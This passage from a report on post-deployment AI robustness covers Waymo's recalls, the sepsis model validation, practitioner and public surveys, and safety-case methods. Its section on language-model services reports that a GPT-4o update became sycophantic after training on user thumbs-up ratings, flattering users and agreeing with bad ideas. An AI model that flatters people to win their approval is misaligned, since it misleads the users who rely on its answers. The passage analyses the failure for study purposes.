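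Waymo also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate is 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and Waymo's is still 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments in this way, which if anything favours the human drivers.

Comparing crash rates could also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo uses the second number, which is the fair comparison because a Waymo car that hits a human driver's car counts as one crashed Waymo vehicle.

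Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes has changed little as its mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an early comparison by Waymo researchers, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. The figure is now 82%, across 38 times the distance. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, used much the same method at 56.7 million miles. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes in its June 2026 update, considers the consistency between cities another reason to believe the result.

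The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, and a car can be hit from behind even when it obeys every traffic rule.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Waymo itself did most of the analysis of its cars' safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the numbers but quotes an interviewee who agrees that they would be more credible if they came from somebody else. He added that the data were public and nobody else had analyzed them.

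The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has since published its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. This smaller reduction is consistent with the earlier findings, because the measure includes many crashes in which nobody was hurt. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system is too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

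*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) concludes that we don't know. That is still true for deaths, but there is now better evidence about injuries on surface streets in these five areas. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and the five areas get hardly any snow. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

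Another complaint is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The average driver is the right benchmark for someone who wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but a sober person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi might prefer a stricter one. Waymo can't calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021.

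The comparison's most important limitation is that it leaves out failures that appear only in incident reports. The rates in the table would not change if Waymo's cars drove past every stopped school bus without touching anyone, or if a car blocked an intersection for an hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests arrived faster than employees could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

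A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2. If a blackout raises the number to 12, the queue grows by 2 every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 12 minutes for an answer that used to take seconds. Nobody could see this problem in years of normal service, because the requests had never come all at once.

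Waymo's account reports 7,000 successful crossings but not the number of cars that stalled, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, makes two criticisms besides the shortage of staff. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe fallback, and he would classify such a system at a lower level of automation than Waymo claims. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may be unable to resolve this if they handle each car's request separately, because someone has to work out which car must move first.

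Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power failures, so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. It also promised to improve its emergency plans. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but the cars will rely more on their own decisions. The change would help less in a blackout that also took down the mobile network and left the cars unable to request confirmation, a scenario Smith raises as speculation.

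### School buses and the repair that came first

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. As a result of the change, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus.

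Neither part was dangerous until the update combined them. The miles Waymo had driven before that release, however safely, provided no evidence about this fault.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a repair outside the normal release schedule. The repair reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the police had issued 12 citations. Waymo reported no collisions and said the cars' sensors for avoiding pedestrians had worked throughout. It was able to complete the repair before filing the recall on 10 December because it owns the cars and updates them itself.

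On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, RQ26006, into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This alone doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the original fault had only about two months to cause incidents and the period after the repair was longer. Judging the repair requires comparing the number of incidents per school bus encountered before and after it. But a complete repair should have left very few incidents of any kind, and the regulator also wants to know whether the later ones had other causes.

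The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

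The software behaved correctly up to the point where it sent the question to a human assistant. Changing its predictions about buses would not have prevented this incident, because the person serving as the fallback made the error. The car could have been programmed to give less weight to a "No" when its cameras showed flashing lights, but letting a car override its human assistants creates other risks.

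Outsiders did much to reveal the problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the agency opened its first investigation after a media report of a single incident. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, reported many of the other incidents. Such cameras are rare, and most of the rules a driverless car might break have no equivalent monitoring, so a short list of reported violations may only mean that others went unrecorded.

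### Closed freeway lanes

A second fault remained after one repair and may have remained after another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. One happened on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, where the cars passed signs marking the ramps as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

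Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so these 13 cases are closer to three independent failures than to 13.

Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. All 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that a repair has lowered a failure rate, an operator's cars must drive about three times the average distance between the old failures without a new one. If cars had entered construction zones once every 500,000 freeway miles, for example, they would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without entering one, or more if the failures were clustered.

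Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) summarises a later recall filing, which lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into a coned-off area a few days later. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites the California Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. These may be separate events, or the same event with conflicting dates. Only an entry after 6 November would be evidence that the software change had failed.

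The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited the repeated entries and a second type of incident, in which a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the Route 101 site, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway rides. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

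On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls affecting 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the repair. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The company called the recalls standard steps in refining its technology and repeated that its cars reduce crashes.

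That reply is true of surface streets but doesn't answer the DMV, because the crash comparison excludes freeways. The absence of collisions is also only mildly reassuring. With so few separate events, there would quite often be no collisions even if the chance of hitting a worker were one in five each time, and at those speeds a collision would likely be fatal.

Other incidents show the limits of what a car can do after it detects a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that recognised a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down, but did not always stop. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), Waymo reported the crash to the agency the same day and said the child's injuries were minor. The crash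 statistics include this incident but not the school-bus violations.

### Clinical systems after release

A hospital usually learns about a failing model more slowly than Waymo does, because a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a collision. The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold it to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. An external validation is a test by people other than the developer on patients from another place, in this case the University of Michigan's hospital.

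Epic had reported that its sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model identified 843 of them, or 33%. Only about 12% of its alerts were correct. Antibiotics were late or missing in just 183 of the 843 stays it identified, and these are the cases in which an alert adds most. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures don't describe the current version, but the case shows how long a widely used product can go without an independent check.

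The same model's performance also declined after release. When Covid-19 arrived in spring 2020, the mix of patients in US hospitals changed within weeks. A study of 24 hospitals found that the daily number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43/0.65 = 2.2). The hospital in Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020. Staff could see this failure quickly because false alarms interrupted their work. If the model had missed more cases instead, the failure would have been harder to notice, because missed cases produce no alerts.

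Even when a hospital measures errors carefully, treatment can distort its record of a model's accuracy, which does not happen in tests on stored images. When a correct alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop full sepsis, and the record then shows a false alarm, so a more useful model can look worse. Hospitals can avoid this by running a model silently for a while, so that nobody acts on its output, but patients do not benefit from it during that time.

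The skills of people who work with a model can also decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. If working with AI does weaken doctors' skills, they become less able to take over the longer the system works well, and a clinic would find this out only when the system fails.

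A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early problems suggest that testing before release was too limited, since the effects of a gradual change in the patient population would take longer to appear. The lack of recalls for the other 890 devices does not show that they work well, because a recall happens only after someone notices a problem, and problems in an unmonitored device can go unnoticed.

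### Two failures in language-model services

Language models fail in ways that are harder to define than a missed case of sepsis. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or had bad ideas. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

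The update included a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal weakened another one that had limited sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to prefer the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the automated test and user trial results.

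The user trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured the approval the model had learned to elicit. The testers' unease was better evidence than the statistics, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing it. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements are good.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

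Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure that took much longer to find. The company had not changed its models, but between August and early September 2025, three separate bugs in the systems that run them made some answers worse:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how the company distributed its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
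- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- From the same day, a change to the code exposed a hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The model then sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

The bugs overlapped and affected different models and hardware, so users' complaints contradicted one another. Some users saw no change, while others got several bad answers in a row because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same wrong server. Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules that limit engineers' access to conversations also made it harder to examine the bad answers.

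The first bug would have gone unnoticed for a long time in an average score. For example, if a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 80% when requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate falls to 89.92% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted. Detecting that drop reliably would take more than a million test questions. A check that each request reached the right type of server would have found the fault on the first day. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service, because tests on a correctly configured server can't detect configuration errors elsewhere.

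### Detection and recovery times

The accounts of these failures are detailed enough to compare how long each operator took to notice the problem and to install a repair.

| Failure | First known effect | Until the operator recognised a problem | Until the repair was fully installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | Within about 5 weeks | 56 days |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 9 days | 79 days |
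| OpenAI, sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | 3 days | About 5 days |
| Anthropic, misdirected requests | 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks | About 6 weeks |

These dates come from the operators, and the times are measured from the first effect they later traced. If an earlier effect went unnoticed, the true times are longer. The last column also does not measure full recovery. Waymo installed both of its repairs on every affected car, but similar incidents followed each repair.

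OpenAI was fastest partly because millions of people noticed the change at once and it had a working earlier version to restore. Waymo's June recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so rolling back would have restored the same fault in handling construction zones. Its only immediate fallback was to keep the cars off the freeway.

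## Surveys of practitioners and the public

Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of a few failures, but most organisations publish none. To find out what usually happens, researchers ask people who build AI systems how they test and repair them. They also ask the public what would make them trust such systems. Surveys can show how common a practice or an opinion is, but not whether any particular system is robust.

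### What a robustness audit should cover

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of requirements for robustness audits. They distinguish a test, which shows how a system behaves under certain conditions, from an audit, which assesses whether all the available evidence supports a stated robustness claim.

They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar for work published since 2019 and found 2,890 records. Two researchers checked these for relevance and quality, leaving 74 studies, from which the team derived 43 requirements. Each requirement specifies what an audit should cover but not how. For the warehouse vehicle, auditors would have to define the disturbances they test, but the list doesn't require them to use 50 lux. The database searches returned only papers that mentioned both practitioners (or a similar word) and interviews or surveys. This kept out many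 irrelevant papers but may also have excluded purely technical work on robustness.

The final list has 44 requirements in 16 categories, which form three groups:

| Group | Requirements | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 | Standards and governance, engagement, definition of robustness, knowledge and skills |
| Functional | 23 | Data, model, outputs, workflow integration, human review, evaluation, monitoring, communication |
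| Quality | 5 | Efficiency, adaptability, accessibility and configurability of the audit itself |

More than a third of the requirements concern people and organisations, such as who may stop a system when a problem remains unsolved.

In July and August 2026, the team invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the first 43 requirements. They received 143 replies and discarded 15 as inconsistent or apparently random. The other 128 people each rated all 43 requirements. Of these 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were in agreement, 12.9% were neutral and 5.9% were in disagreement. Support was highest for audit tools that work with a system's existing infrastructure (88.3%), followed by checks on data quality (87.5%) and written reports of risks, evidence and conclusions (86.7%).

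Owotogbe and colleagues called a requirement "strongly supported" if at least 75% of respondents agreed with it and the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Two of the 43 requirements fell short. One was to give priority to the stakeholders most exposed to a failure (71.9%), and the other concerned training methods that improve robustness, such as adversarial training (73.4%). The gap is smaller than the label suggests, because 75% of the 128 respondents is 96 people, and these two requirements had 92 and 94 supporters, while two others passed with 97.

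The requirement on training may have had less support because of its wording. The list of ratings describes it as a requirement to "apply" such methods, and one respondent warned against confusing auditing with engineering. Auditors who retrained the vehicle's network would be judging their own work. A similar requirement, which asked auditors only to assess whether corrections to a model's outputs worked, had 82.8% support.

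### Objections and a missing requirement

Respondents also wrote 586 usable comments. None led the team to remove a requirement, but 394 led to changes in wording or scope.

Many respondents wanted common definitions and measures, so that buyers could compare audits, but didn't want everyone to use the same tools. A fixed set of tests would soon be out of date, as happened with the fixed lists of attacks on language models. Others feared that the full list would overburden low-risk systems, and proposed retesting only after changes that could affect the claim, such as a new camera on the vehicle but not a new coat of paint.

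Workflow integration had the highest support of all 16 categories, at 86.2%, but some respondents said an audit can be valid without it. A small company without automated development tools can still keep good test records. One respondent considered dashboards optional, and others insisted that dashboards can't replace documented evidence. At least one respondent also warned that human review can turn into "rubber-stamping".

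Two people independently noticed that the list did not specifically cover outside components and suppliers. Owotogbe and colleagues added this as the 44th requirement after the survey, so it has no ratings. If the vehicle's network is built on another company's pretrained model, for example, auditors should identify this dependency, assess what would happen if the model failed or changed, and state how far limited access to it weakens their conclusion.

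The high level of agreement is weak evidence that the requirements improve audits. Only 8.3% of those invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Of the 128 respondents, 57% were between 18 and 24 years old, about four in five had at most three years' experience assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Respondents also did not have to choose between requirements. Few people would object to checking data quality, but a company with two weeks for an audit needs to know which checks to drop. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived relevance, and propose comparing audits of the same system with and without the list. If researchers first planted known faults in that system, they could also count how many each group of auditors found.

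### How developers find and repair faults

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Seventy per cent had encountered problems in systems already in use, and 77% monitored such systems. Three quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems, compared with slightly under half of those who didn't. Monitoring is unlikely to cause failures, so the gap probably arises because teams without it overlook some of theirs, or because teams start monitoring after something has gone wrong. If overlooked failures explain even part of the gap, a report of no problems from a team without monitoring gives little reassurance.

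Finding and fixing a problem took 16% of respondents less than a day and 44% one or two days. About 40% needed three days or more, including 12% who needed over a week. The true delays are probably longer, because respondents could report only problems somebody had noticed.

In a smaller survey, reported in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to pick their five biggest difficulties with models in use. Their main worry was unnoticed problems. Nineteen chose silent failure, in which a model gives wrong answers without any error message, 17 chose data unlike the training data, and 9 chose attacks. Practitioners most commonly discovered that a model was not working through user feedback (19 people), ahead of monitoring tools (16), even though users are badly placed to report silent failures such as a missed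 diagnosis.

When a model starts to behave abnormally, 21 of the 30 respondents recommended retraining it and 10 recommended replacing it. Only one suggested undoing the most recent change, writing it in under "Other". Because rollback wasn't a listed option, the survey doesn't measure how many teams use it. Respondents to Naveed and colleagues did mention rollback, along with spare components and automatic switching to a backup. Retraining is a poor emergency measure because it takes time and the new network needs testing again. A rollback like OpenAI's can give users a working model while engineers look for the cause.

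Naveed and colleagues summarise older studies, which are now mainly of historical interest. Zimelewicz and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners and found that most models in use had no monitoring. Eighteen engineers told Shankar and colleagues that keeping models running was largely manual work. The 77% in the newer survey doesn't prove that practice has improved, since people who monitor their systems are more likely to answer a survey about monitoring. Respondents who do monitor their systems complained of extra work and of false alarms that lead staff to ignore alerts.

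In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about how their organisations assess AI. Thirteen described a rush to introduce it without properly considering the risks, and eight mentioned a lack of assessment tools. Ten said they had to trust that suppliers were compliant, which supports the case for the 44th requirement. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers, so the interviews are better evidence about management than about testing.

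Opinions about a safeguard can change once people see it. Abdelkader and colleagues surveyed respondents before and after showing them an example of the safeguards they had designed. Beforehand, 80% agreed that a system needs clear notifications and error codes, but afterwards only 50% considered the error codes effective. Support for checking inputs rose from 43% to 70%. The two sets of questions were not identical, but the shifts suggest that the ratings of the 43 audit requirements could also change once auditors try them.

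### What the public says would raise its trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), so the answers are about two years old. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the study, but the university team carried it out independently.

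Over half of the respondents (54%) were wary of trusting AI. They had more confidence in its technical ability than in its safety and security. The researchers then asked whether certain measures would make them more willing to trust a system:

| Measure | Would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| People can refuse to let the system use their data | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
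| People can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Organisations train employees in safe use | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures the system | 74% |

In the 17 countries with earlier data, average support for such measures rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. Monitoring and human override are closely related to robustness and resilience, so the public and practitioners want some of the same things. Independent assurance has the least support, though three quarters still favour it. Some people may not know what it involves, or may distrust the companies that would provide it. As in the practitioner survey, respondents did not have to choose between measures, so the small differences among the first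 seven are a poor guide to what people value most.

Gillespie and colleagues also estimated how strongly different beliefs predict trust. The strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, combined the belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Expected benefits had a coefficient of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08. These are associations between answers to one questionnaire, and generally optimistic people may simply have answered every question favourably. Improving a law would therefore not necessarily raise trust as much as the model implies.

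People's belief that safeguards are adequate is often based on little knowledge of them. Across four questions, an average of 43% of respondents considered the existing protections sufficient, but only 17% knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. So on average, at least 26% considered the protections sufficient without knowing of any such rule. Such trust could rise or fall without any change in the AI systems.

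### How reliance changes after errors

People's use of AI can also differ from what they say about it. In the same survey, 66% used AI regularly and 54% were wary of it, so at least a fifth were regular users who were wary of it. About two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI advice.

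In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance directly by having 577 US adults bid money to use an AI tool. Participants first watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams and saw it fail once, three times or five times. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because the bid affected whether participants bought access but not the price they paid, their best strategy was to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

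The last column below multiplies the reward by the success rate that each group had seen.

| Failures seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Expected reward at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People relied less on the tool after seeing more errors, but only slightly. The expected reward fell by $0.20 between the first and last rows, while bids fell by only $0.06. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Still, people who had seen a good tool undervalued it by more than those who had seen a bad one.

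Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. If the same holds for the warehouse, workers may become no more careful after seeing the vehicle miss someone in plain view than after seeing it miss someone behind thick dust, even though an error in easy conditions is more worrying. In a questionnaire, however, participants' expectations of AI fell significantly more after easy errors. This may be another gap between attitudes and behaviour, though both effects were small.

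There is less evidence on how people's trust changes when a system recovers. Anthis and colleagues didn't let participants see the tool improve. They cite an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues that followed trust after errors, but its system only recommended answers to multiple-choice questions, and people may react differently to a tool that writes or draws. The advice in the chess experiment never became good again, so the results can't show whether people would have noticed a repair. An experiment could test recovery by restoring the system's accuracy partway through and measuring how long people take to rely on it again.

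How a system responds to its own errors can also affect users. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a review of chatbot research, reports that missing explanations can damage trust and that blunt refusals lead some users to give up. When a person repairs a mistake well, others sometimes trust them more than they did before it. A developer could use this effect to win users back with a well-written apology without fixing the fault, so renewed trust is not evidence that the system has recovered.

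## Assurance cases: combining the evidence in one argument

A proof, a test score or a survey informs only part of the decision about whether the warehouse vehicle may drive among people. An assurance case combines the evidence in a single argument. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case begins with a claim about a system in stated conditions. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and includes the reasons why these are enough to establish it. The breakdown continues until each claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The case also lists assumptions and any defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if they proved correct.

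One claim might be that the vehicle stops safely when its camera fails. The evidence could come from a series of injected faults, and the argument would consist of the reasons why these faults represent the ones that occur in use. One assumption is that the floor is dry. A defeater is that forklifts sometimes leak oil on it.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case from British defence standards, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A case for using a system in a warehouse with a level floor therefore doesn't cover using it in one with a sloping floor.

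The practice developed in British heavy industry. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator knows the installation best, so it has to argue that the installation is safe instead of ticking off the regulator's rules. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that standards and regulations now require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

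### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages, each with a template argument that engineers fill in as they develop the component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian braking system and notes that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must recognise stop signs.

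In Stage 1, engineers set the scope by starting from the hazards of the whole car and working out what the component must do to control them. In the example, it must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, and it may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, 1% still allows a false sign about every three seconds, so other software must combine several frames before the car brakes. A backup that doesn't use machine learning can reduce what the network has to achieve.

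In stage 2, engineers translate these needs into requirements that they can measure on a model. AMLAS always requires at least one for performance and one for robustness. Here, the performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The robustness requirement is to keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Because a model can reach the combined score despite a weakness in one of its parts, the engineers also have to show that a model with this score meets each of the original needs.

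Stage 3 covers data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. To be complete, the data must meet the robustness requirement by including images of every feasible combination of conditions. The six features in the example have three or four levels each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including the impossible ones. The example's developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. People outside the development team collect the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep that data from the developers.

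The developers train and choose a model in stage 4, and record how their decisions affect its robustness. If their own tests show more failures in bright sunlight, they return to stage 3 for more sunlit images.

In stage 5, an independent team checks every requirement by test, proof or both. To test fog, the team increases its density until the model's score falls below 0.90, then argues that fog in normal driving stays below that density. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof about pixel changes smaller than 0.06 is little evidence of how the model handles rain. A failed check can send the project back to the data, the training or even the requirements. Changing a requirement is legitimate if the hazard analysis was wrong, but not merely because the model failed.

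Stage 6 is deployment. The car's computer may store the network's weights less precisely than the developers' machines did, so engineers repeat the verification there. They also monitor the assumptions behind the assurance case. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight can measure the light and hand control to a human driver at dusk. Monitoring can also uncover new hazards. During clinical use of a prostate cancer tool, its developers found that it could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and they revised their hazard analysis.

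Teams have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that people can carry out the method, but showing that it prevents accidents would require a comparison with similar systems developed without it. Paterson and colleagues still regard the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. They designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, not for language models.

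### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements older standards on faulty parts and on functions that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. It requires vehicle makers to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, analyse how its errors could cause harm, test it, and plan how to keep it safe once it is on the road. They then combine the results in an assurance argument.

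UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also calls for makers to attach safety performance indicators to their claims. These are measurements that show whether a claim is still true in use. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the warehouse vehicle makes at most one needless stop an hour. If the log shows three, the claim is false even if nobody was hurt, and the maker has to find out what else in the argument depended on it.

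### A case for the warehouse vehicle

A small assurance case could have the top claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe around people in this warehouse at speeds up to 2 metres per second and in light from 50 to 300 lux. The results below are invented and include the dim-light test, in which the measured rate met the criterion but its lower bound did not.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
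|---|---|---|
| The network detects at least 87% of workers per image at 50 lux | 1,760 of 2,000 images; lower bound 86.6% | The claim itself |
| Slight sensor noise doesn't hide a worker | Proof for 1,000 stored images, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel | Other images, dim light, dust |
| Printed clothing doesn't hide a worker | 200 patterns computed to fool this network, none successful | Patterns from a better attacker |
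| The vehicle stops within 3 metres when its camera fails | 3,000 injected faults, no failure | Wet or oily floors, unlisted faults |
| Operators notice when conditions leave the tested range | Light sensor, log of needless stops and bumper contacts | Misses that leave no trace |

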